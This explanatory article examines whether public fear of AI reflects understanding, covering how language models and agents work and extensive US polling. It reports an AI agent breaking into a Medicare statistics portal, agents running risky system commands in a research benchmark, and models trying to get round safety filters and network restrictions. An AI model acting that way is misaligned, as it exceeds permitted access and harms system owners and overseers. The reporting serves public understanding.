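# Public fear of advanced AI and technical understanding of what AI systems do

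## How AI agents work and what it means to understand them

Public fear of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers everyday worries, such as losing a job or falling for a scam, and existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or AI agents, which connect a language model to tools so that it can act on other computers. Nearly everyone has heard of AI, but that does not mean they know how it works. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 96% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI, and that 8% named robots or science fiction as the first technology that came to mind.

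A common complaint is that people fear AI because they do not understand it. Judging whether this is true requires some idea of what there is to understand.

### How a language model learns and answers

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The program receives "Mary" and computes a probability for each word that might follow. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters or weights, to make "had" slightly more probable next time. Then the program receives "Mary had", and the cycle repeats. Raschka's *Next-token prediction* points out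 that nobody has to label the text, because it supplies both the inputs and the right answers. Strictly speaking, the program predicts "tokens", which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces.

A score called the loss measures how far off each prediction was. The usual formula is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training searches for weights that keep the average loss low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage, called pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

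Training produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights, rather than a list of rules that a person could read. No programmer typed in the fact that Kate Winslet starred in *Titanic*. A program can predict text about films more easily if its weights somehow encode who played whom, so training tends to produce such weights. CSET gives an early example from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained a model only to predict the next character of product reviews. Part of the model turned out to be very good at separating favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, though nobody had trained it to do so. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a poor guide to what such a program can do, even though it fairly describes the training procedure.

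A model answers a question using the same computation as in training, but its weights stay fixed. Given the words "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one of the more likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the top candidate, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. The same process produces both true sentences and fluent false ones.

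### How further training changes behaviour

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In CSET's example, the prompt "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" leads such a model to produce the function, because working code usually follows a sentence like that. "Please write a Python function" probably would not. The model will also reproduce the abuse and dangerous information in its training text.

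Developers therefore train the model further. They may use a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which training software scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers have used these methods to train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this with large gains on hard problems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the same sequence of pre-training, on internet text, other datasets and text from other models, followed by further training towards a written "constitution" of values.

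Scoring a model's outputs during training makes some kinds of output more likely and others less likely. It doesn't install rules the way a programmer would, and it can strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. For example, rewarding a model for finishing tasks could plausibly also train it to persist when a sensible person would stop and ask.

### How tools turn a model into an agent

A language model by itself can only produce text. To build an agent, developers add software, often called scaffolding, that gives the model a description of the available tools, such as a browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a request for a tool in the agreed format, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based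 on environmental feedback in a loop". In an agent, the model's output determines what happens next, whereas in a fixed workflow a programmer sets the order of steps in advance. The loop stops when the task is done, the agent pauses for a person's decision, or it reaches a limit such as a maximum number of steps.

What an agent can damage depends on its tools. Willison (2025), in *Agents*, relays the engineer Chip Huyen's distinction between tools that only read and tools that change something. This distinction is less clear on the open web, because even a search form sends input to someone else's server, and a badly built server may treat that input as a command.

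Suppose a researcher asks an agent how much the government spent on asthma medicines last year in each region. The text at first contains the request and the list of tools, and the model outputs a web search request. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then outputs a request to open a government statistics portal, and the scaffolding adds the page's contents, including a form with menus for year and medicine. The agent submits the form, and the portal returns a national total with no regional figures.

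The agent can now report the national total and explain that the regional figures are missing, ask the researcher what to do, or look for another source. It can also alter the request that the form sends, to see whether the server will release a file that the menus do not offer. Programmers often do this when they test their own systems, and the training text contains many examples. If the server returns the file, the result enters the text as progress and the next step builds on it. Unless the developers have added a separate check, only training can keep the agent from taking the file, and only if it has made the model's output sensitive to the difference between data that an agency publishes and data that its server happens to release.

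The unintended action therefore comes from something the request left out. The researcher never said "use only what the agency has chosen to publish", because no human assistant would need to be told. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, call an instruction an imperfect proxy for what the user wants, and argue that nobody could close the gap by listing every constraint in advance. They also distinguish this kind of failure from a slip, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". In their main example, a user asks an agent to set up an account with restricted access, and the agent turns on password login for the whole machine. Every step was deliberate in the sense that it served the task as the agent understood it, but together the steps made the computer less secure.

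Something close to the asthma example happened in June 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried several techniques to get the information, then gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) adds two details that make the case less innocent than the asthma story. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency, and it was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

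How often agents behave like this depends heavily on which tasks are examined. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 90 computer tasks built around three weak points. Some tasks hide a problem in the context, as when an agent that has to share agenda notes with colleagues also sends the private notes in the same document. Others are ambiguous, as when a folder holds two scripts and the agent runs one without opening it, deleting every file. The rest are contradictory or impossible, and the missing regional figures are a mild example of an impossible task. Agents that could not create a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition through the normal menus then tried sensitive system commands, which sometimes left the test machine unable to start. Across nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, agents showed an intention to continue regardless in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried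 it out in 41.3%.

Those numbers are high, but the researchers designed and refined the tasks to bring the behaviour out, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company provides a better figure. Anthropic found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, not pursuing an independent goal. This is the company's own count, and it can include only what the monitoring caught. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases in every million responses, and one agent task can take many responses.

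The lack of a harmful motive in these cases does not limit the damage an agent can do. It also does not rule out AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own, which Jones and colleagues treat as a separate risk.

### Purpose, mechanism and cause

"Understanding AI" can mean at least three things. Knowledge of purpose is knowing what a system is for, such as that a chatbot answers questions or that an agent looks things up and fills in forms. Knowledge of mechanism is knowing how the system produces its output, roughly at the level of the account above. Knowledge of cause is being able to explain why a system did one particular thing, such as why the agent altered the form's request instead of reporting that the figures were missing.

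Most people who use a chatbot know what it is for. Technical understanding, as surveys can measure it, is mainly knowledge of how developers train a system, how it produces output and what it can act on. Researchers test this with factual questions, because people's ratings of their own knowledge measure something different. Someone with this technical knowledge would not be surprised that an agent can overstep even when the request is harmless, and would know to ask which tools it had.

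Much less is known about why agents act as they do. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a fault to a line of code. An agent's log shows which commands ran and in what order, and its chain of thought shows what text came before each command. Jones and colleagues use that text to tell deliberate steps from slips, but they warn that it may not faithfully reflect the computation that produced the action. Developers have only a partial advantage over others in explaining an agent's actions, because the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

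The complaint that people fear AI out of ignorance is ambiguous. If it means that frightened people do not know how AI systems work, a good explanation could fix the problem, and one could test whether their fear declines afterwards. If it means that they cannot say why an AI system does what it does, the people who built it largely cannot either, and some unease seems reasonable.

### Three comparisons inside one claim

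The claim examined here is that most people who worry about advanced AI have little idea how the systems work, often learn of incidents months late, and distrust the companies that explain them, so their fear exceeds their understanding. People who accept this claim often conclude that the fear is exaggerated. That conclusion needs a different kind of evidence, because fear can exceed understanding without exceeding either the harm recorded so far or the actual danger.

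The comparison between fear and understanding is the one that surveys can address, but only indirectly, because the two have no common unit. A quiz score can't be subtracted from an anxiety rating. To be testable, the claim that fear exceeds understanding could mean either that the people who fear AI most know least about it, or that people would fear it less if they learned more. The first could be true without the second, since a third factor such as age or general trust might affect both fear and knowledge.

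Comparing fear with recorded harm requires counting incidents, losses, injuries and deaths. The count includes only what somebody has discovered and disclosed, and it is incomplete even for familiar harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-assisted fraud and blackmail as well documented but says there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

The actual danger depends on how likely future harms are and how bad they would be, including harms that have never occurred. The evidence on risks from future systems consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench useless measures and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

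Evidence about how well people understand AI does not settle how dangerous it is. Someone who knows nothing about electricity is still right to fear a fallen power line and keep well away from it. An engineer may understand a machine thoroughly and still not be cautious enough around it.

A short track record does not settle how dangerous AI agents are. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, independent of other years. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a decade would usually pass without one even though the hazard is serious. Capable AI agents have existed for far less than a decade, and they keep changing, which makes their past record weaker evidence of either future safety or future harm.

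Recorded incidents can still change an estimate of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's assessment of the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents did little damage, but they were evidence about how such systems might behave when more is at stake.

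Proof that AI is seriously dangerous would not show that the public understands it. People could be right to worry but unable to say what a language model does, or they could be worried about a different danger from the one the evidence supports.

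## What people fear about AI and how the fear has changed

Americans are far more often worried about AI than enthusiastic about it. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asks people how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults who answered in June 2026 were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

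Polls from that autumn, after a run of public warnings about AI agents, gave similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% expected more good than harm, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC polling centre between 24 and 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), based on an October poll of 2,545 adults, found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from mid-September, found that most Americans worry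 about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it.

People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States or Britain, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys from several countries. Most of the surveys in the review come from North America and Europe, and the American figures are not a measure of how much people worldwide fear AI.

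### How the question changes the answer

The public can look mildly uneasy or badly frightened about AI, depending on which answers a poll offers. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, with no middle answer, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. In May Gallup (2026) asked 3,270 adults a similar question but included the option that AI does equal amounts of both. Just over half chose it, leaving 39% for harm and 9% for good. The middle answer therefore drew more people away from the optimistic side than from the pessimistic side. Gallup's pessimists are a minority but outnumber the optimists by more than four to one, so people can cite the same poll to play the fear down or up.

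Polls differ most on human extinction. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. YouGov asked 2,177 adults about technology in general in February and March. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll in September.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
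| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | A "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction from AI is likely | About a quarter |

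Some of this spread may come from differences in dates and samples, but one person could give all of these answers without contradiction. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity could reasonably be very concerned while denying that extinction is likely. Questions about "concern" combine how probable people think an outcome is with how bad it would be. Quinnipiac's wording also sets a low bar, since a person can think something "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival without expecting extinction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if "risk" means any chance worth worrying about, but the figure doesn't measure how many people expect a catastrophe.

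Public fear of AI looks smaller next to other concerns. When an earlier YouGov survey asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to be one, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 67% for world war. AI ranked third from the bottom. About a quarter of the voters polled by The Argument thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important political issues. Many people apparently agree that AI might kill everyone when a pollster raises it, but give higher priority to issues such as prices.

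People also report more worry for society than for themselves. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. The gap was wider in an April Fox News poll of voters (Balara, 2026), in which 56% said AI hurts job creation in the country and 30% said it hurts their own lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) found that Americans expected job losses, but most workers did not expect to lose their own jobs. A question about "society" will therefore usually find more fear than one about "you". The gap is not necessarily irrational, because misinformation and inequality are primarily harms to society, and a person can expect a million job losses without expecting to lose their own job.

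Roser compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive answers in every one. That finding is well supported for general questions about AI, but questions about a narrower subject can produce the opposite result. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about the use of AI in science and technology. In that survey, 45.4% agreed at least somewhat that it would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. Yet more of the same respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes (69.5%) than valuable ones (51.7%).

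An experiment from October 2025 suggests that pollsters increase people's fear of AI only slightly when they describe its dangers. According to Travis M. in *Study Report*, the website Clearer Thinking showed 403 online participants 16 possible concerns about AI, from job loss to superintelligence. A random half saw one-sentence definitions, and the other half also saw longer descriptions with examples, such as scammers cloning a child's voice to ask a parent for money. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Both groups saw the whole list of dangers, so the experiment cannot show how much concern people would have expressed without it.

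Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out "opt-in" panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3%. YouGov's panel and Clearer Thinking's sample were both opt-in, so their percentages deserve less weight than those of Pew, Gallup, AP-NORC or Quinnipiac. Opt-in polls are more useful for comparing groups or years, provided that their errors stay roughly the same.

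### Which fears depend on beliefs about how AI works

Many of the most common fears about AI do not come even partly from misunderstanding it.

Pew found that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Expecting fewer jobs requires believing that AI will be able to do the work and that employers will choose it when it is cheaper. Either belief could be wrong, but knowing how a language model predicts tokens does little to show whether it is. A warehouse worker who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a giant database may still be right that their employer is trying to do without people like them.

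Fears about misuse are similar. People who worry about faked voices on the phone, or about governments using AI to watch their critics, fear what other people will do with a tool. Clearer Thinking's participants ranked misinformation, scams and authoritarian control as their top three concerns, and superintelligence 13th out of 16. Fears about privacy also belong in this group. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

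Fear of AI acting on its own depends much more on beliefs about what makes AI act. Today's agents can overstep simply because doing so helps finish a task, so someone who expects a system to develop a hatred of humans and turn on them has a poor picture of how these agents work. A better understanding might calm that person, or it might replace a remote worry with a more immediate one.

When Quinnipiac asked people in September 2026 to choose between these two fears, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is probably the most useful single result for judging the complaint that the public fears AI out of ignorance, because it suggests that the larger part of the fear would remain if people understood how AI works. But Quinnipiac asked only which concern was greater, so many of the 52% may also fear autonomous agents.

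Several common fears are hard to classify as fears of AI itself or of how people use it. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", more than for any other danger the poll reported. A criminal can use AI to break into a computer, but an agent can also break in by itself while doing a harmless task, as OpenAI's agent did with the Australian Medicare portal. The poll did not separate the two. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is similarly ambiguous, because respondents might be thinking of an AI that escapes control or of a terrorist who uses AI to design a disease. The ABC poll also found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, which is more a fear about human habits than about machines.

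Individuals also mix these fears. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, quotes a truck driver from rural Minnesota who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". In Clearer Thinking's data, people who worried more about one of the 16 concerns tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Poll answers about any one danger of AI therefore probably reflect, in part, the respondent's general attitude to AI.

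### When concern rose

Pew's surveys are the best guide to the trend because Pew has asked the same kind of sample nearly the same question since 2021. The overall share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply once and has hardly changed since.

| Survey | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | More excited than concerned, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
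| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 9% |

The full results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) show that a change in question wording does not explain the jump in concern. Pew changed its wording after 2021, when it had asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023, and concern rose by 14 points between those two surveys. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two weeks before the December survey, so the rise coincided with chatbots becoming famous. Gottfried and colleagues report that only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so most people were not reacting to their own use of it. By 2026, 44% had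 used it, and the overall level of concern was still 52%.

The rise in fear was over by August 2023, so the incidents of 2026 cannot have caused it. This counts against the idea that people fear AI mainly because they have heard about agents breaking into computer systems.

Since 2023, concern about AI has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancel out, so the total has stayed flat. Each age group is a smaller sample, so a single year's figure may be off by several points, but the fall in the older group continued through three surveys in a row. Young adults have also become more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

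Answers to other repeated questions have been less steady than answers to Pew's. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting harm from AI in Quinnipiac's polls rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. Pew recorded a change of only two points over about the same period, perhaps because its question gave people who already felt more concerned than excited no way to report that their concern had grown.

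Quinnipiac's polling found almost no reaction to the September 2026 warnings on the harm question, which went from 55% in March to 53%. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, too early to show any reaction. Even if opinion had not changed, two random samples of about 1,400 people would differ by up to 3.7 points in 19 cases out of 20, so a small rise could have gone undetected, but a large one is very unlikely. Views on the pace of AI also look stable, though this comparison is rougher because it uses different pollsters. In February 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, in May 71% told YouGov (2026) that it was moving too fast, and in late September AP-NORC's figure was 64%.

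Neither question is well suited to measuring alarm about rogue agents. Someone can take seriously a report that an agent broke into a government website and still expect AI to do no more harm than before in their own daily life. Answers to a question about catastrophe should reflect that alarm more. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November found 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% on a near-identical question in late 2024.

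Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain after the September warnings, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

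The news of that September probably does not explain all of the rise among liberals, because some of the political shift was older. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults in July and August. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats since late 2024, and had risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall figure barely changed, at 46%. Democrats were therefore already turning against AI before the warnings, which may have added to the change. News of incidents alone would also not explain why conservatives hardly moved, since they could read the same reports. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to ABC News, and people who trust him may have discounted them.

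### Worry and use

Chatbot use has grown even though more than half the country thinks AI will do more harm than good. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question, and that 24% used them every day. One in five adults had asked a chatbot medical questions.

In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI daily said they were worried about it. Receptivity, meaning a person's willingness to use AI for a task, is therefore a poor measure of how much they fear it.

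AI use is associated with less fear of some outcomes and more fear of others. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. In YouGov's earlier survey of extinction threats, however, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were worried about the end of humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. These associations do not show that using AI changes people's fears. Dislike of AI may keep some people from trying it, and an interest in AI may lead others both to use it and to read about the worst that could happen.

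Using a chatbot is weak evidence that somebody's stated fear of AI is insincere. A person who gives up chatbots loses their benefits and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of mass unemployment or catastrophe. Fear of losing a job can even be a reason to learn to use them. Chatbot use is better evidence when the feared harm would fall on the individual user. Someone who expects AI to leak personal information but still tells a chatbot about a medical problem has presumably decided that the answer is worth the risk. Whether people give up small benefits like this to avoid a risk is better evidence of how strongly they fear it than a survey answer, but pollsters rarely ask about it.

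## What people know about AI and whether knowledge changes fear

Most Americans know what a chatbot is for, but most don't know how it produces an answer. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 US adults and published the full data. Mishra's analysis of the data, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), found that 86% knew chatbots write and answer questions in text. Only 28% knew that a chatbot responds by guessing which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

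The public barely did better than the 25% expected from choosing at random among those four answers. But people were not choosing at random, since far more than 6% would then have picked the hidden human. Many of them have a definite but mistaken idea of how a chatbot works.

They did somewhat better on training, where 39% knew that the system had read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Comparing the two questions shows that at least 11% of adults knew where a chatbot's abilities come from but gave a wrong account of how it answers. They may think the text is still stored inside the model. The database answer is understandable, since a chatbot connected to a search tool does retrieve pages. But the model still composes the reply by prediction and can misstate a page it has just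 retrieved.

Using chatbots does not seem to correct these beliefs. Among regular users, 27% chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database answer. About half of all adults (51%) knew that "hallucination" means making things up, and people who never use chatbots did slightly better than those who do (52% to 49%). Daily use shows people what a chatbot is good for and perhaps where it fails, but little about how it works.

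In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, such as one in which it answers a trivia question wrongly. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the output, including hallucination, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting or using data badly.

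Americans are also hearing much more about AI, but this has not clearly changed how much they fear it. The share of adults who have heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Most of the growth came after August 2023, when the figure was 33%, and overall concern about AI has hardly changed since then. If hearing more about AI calmed or alarmed most people, concern should have changed, but opposite effects in different groups could have cancelled out, as the changes among younger and older adults did.

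### False fears and false comforts

Each mistaken picture of a chatbot would make some fears more likely and others less likely.

A person who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has a reason to trust them, because somebody presumably checked what went into it. Mishra suspects that this belief causes many problems with AI misinformation. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 58% of heavy AI users had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. But some of those users may have skipped the check because earlier advice had turned out well, regardless of how they thought AI worked. Believing that a chatbot searches a database could also make people wrongly fear that anything they type becomes an entry other users can find.

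Someone who believes a chatbot follows a script would expect the company to have approved every sentence. That is comforting until the chatbot produces something vile, and then it looks as if an employee wrote it on purpose. Similarly, someone who believes programmers wrote the rules would think a company could stop an agent from breaking into websites by adding a rule against it, so any break-in must be due to negligence or malice. People who imagine a human typing the replies can count on that human's common sense, but they have to worry about a stranger reading their messages.

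None of these pictures gives a person much reason to fear an AI agent acting on its own. Two-thirds of adults chose the database or the script, neither of which can try another way in when a website refuses a request. If these adults applied that picture consistently, they would find the Medicare break-in hard to believe, or assume that somebody had ordered it. Ignorance of this kind should make people less afraid of agents than the facts warrant, though people who complain about public ignorance usually assume the opposite.

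People may not be that consistent, and the same person could think of ChatGPT as a reference book and of "AI" as the machine in a film. In the Searchlight survey, 21% thought hallucination meant that the AI "creates images in its mind". Imagining the Digital Future (2025) found that 22% of people who use language models said their main one seems to express empathy, and 7% said theirs seems to respond in a jealous way. Someone who thinks a chatbot can be jealous might reasonably fear its malice, but might equally confide in it because it seems to care.

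Even the correct answer can give false comfort, if someone concludes that a program which only guesses the next word must be harmless.

Correcting a factual error would probably reduce fear in some cases. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes a 2020 survey of 264 visitors to an American state fair. Of these visitors, 88% wrongly believed that surgical robots already operate autonomously in standard practice, and 55% were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery. A patient who learned that a surgeon controls the robot would have less reason to fear an upcoming operation, but might still dislike the idea of a robot operating alone.

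Mishra does not report whether people who chose the database were more or less worried than the rest. The Searchlight survey also asked about attitudes to AI and its data are public, so a researcher could check how closely mistaken beliefs are linked to fear.

### The deficit model

In science communication research, the "deficit model" is the view that people fear a technology because they lack knowledge, and that supplying it would reduce the fear. The model has had mixed success outside AI. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 193 surveys from 40 countries, Allum and colleagues found that people who knew more science had slightly more favourable attitudes towards it. Genetically modified food fits the model fairly well. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most extreme opponents of this food scored lowest on factual questions while rating their own understanding highest. McPhetres and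 colleagues found in the same year that people who learned about the underlying science became more positive.

Climate change, although a hazard rather than a technology, is the best-known counterexample. Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that Americans with more scientific knowledge and numerical skill were more divided in their concern about it, because those who knew most tended to hold the typical view of their cultural group more strongly. If the same is true of AI, teaching people about it could widen the gap between liberals and conservatives without changing the average level of concern.

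Biały and colleagues conclude that support for AI and resistance to it are "not merely a function of knowledge or technological literacy". They also point to cultural meanings, ethical considerations and people's relationships with institutions. Some of the research they review fits the deficit model. More educated people were more favourable to AI in Turkey and Spain, and people more familiar with AI trusted it more in studies from the United States and India. But in an American experiment on medical diagnosis, telling people that the AI was more accurate than doctors did not increase their trust in it. Trust rose sharply when the researchers let people choose between the AI and a doctor while nudging them towards the AI.

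The review also covers a 2021 study in which Alam and Mueller tested explanations of a diagnostic AI. Explaining why the system had reached a particular diagnosis raised trust, while a general account of how it worked did not do so immediately. Public lessons about AI can usually offer only the general account, and developers often cannot reliably explain a particular decision.

### Why people who know less are keener to use AI

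The most detailed research on AI knowledge and attitudes is mainly about receptivity to AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) measured objective AI literacy, a person's score on factual questions about AI, in six studies of individuals and compared countries in a seventh. The studies mostly linked lower literacy to a greater desire to use AI. Most people the researchers polled expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more, and all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

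Study 1 compared 27 countries using an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity and a late-2021 Ipsos poll on attitudes to AI products. Where the index was twice as high, receptivity to these products was about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. This is the weakest of the seven studies for judging whether knowledge changes fear, because the number of AI specialists in a country is a poor guide to what its other citizens know.

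Individuals in the remaining studies took a quiz of 25 questions (Studies 2, 4 and 6) or 17 questions (Studies 3, 5 and 7). The last column of the table shows each published result converted into the difference associated with five more correct answers.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Difference in receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 lower |
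| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool over six months, from 1 to 5 | 0.5 lower |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, representative on age, sex, ethnicity and region | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks, from 1 to 7 | 0.5 lower |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four general statements, such as that AI products make life easier, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 lower |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks, from 1 to 7 | 0.25 lower |
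| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks, from 1 to 7 | 0.6 lower if the tasks seem to need human qualities, 0.4 higher if not |

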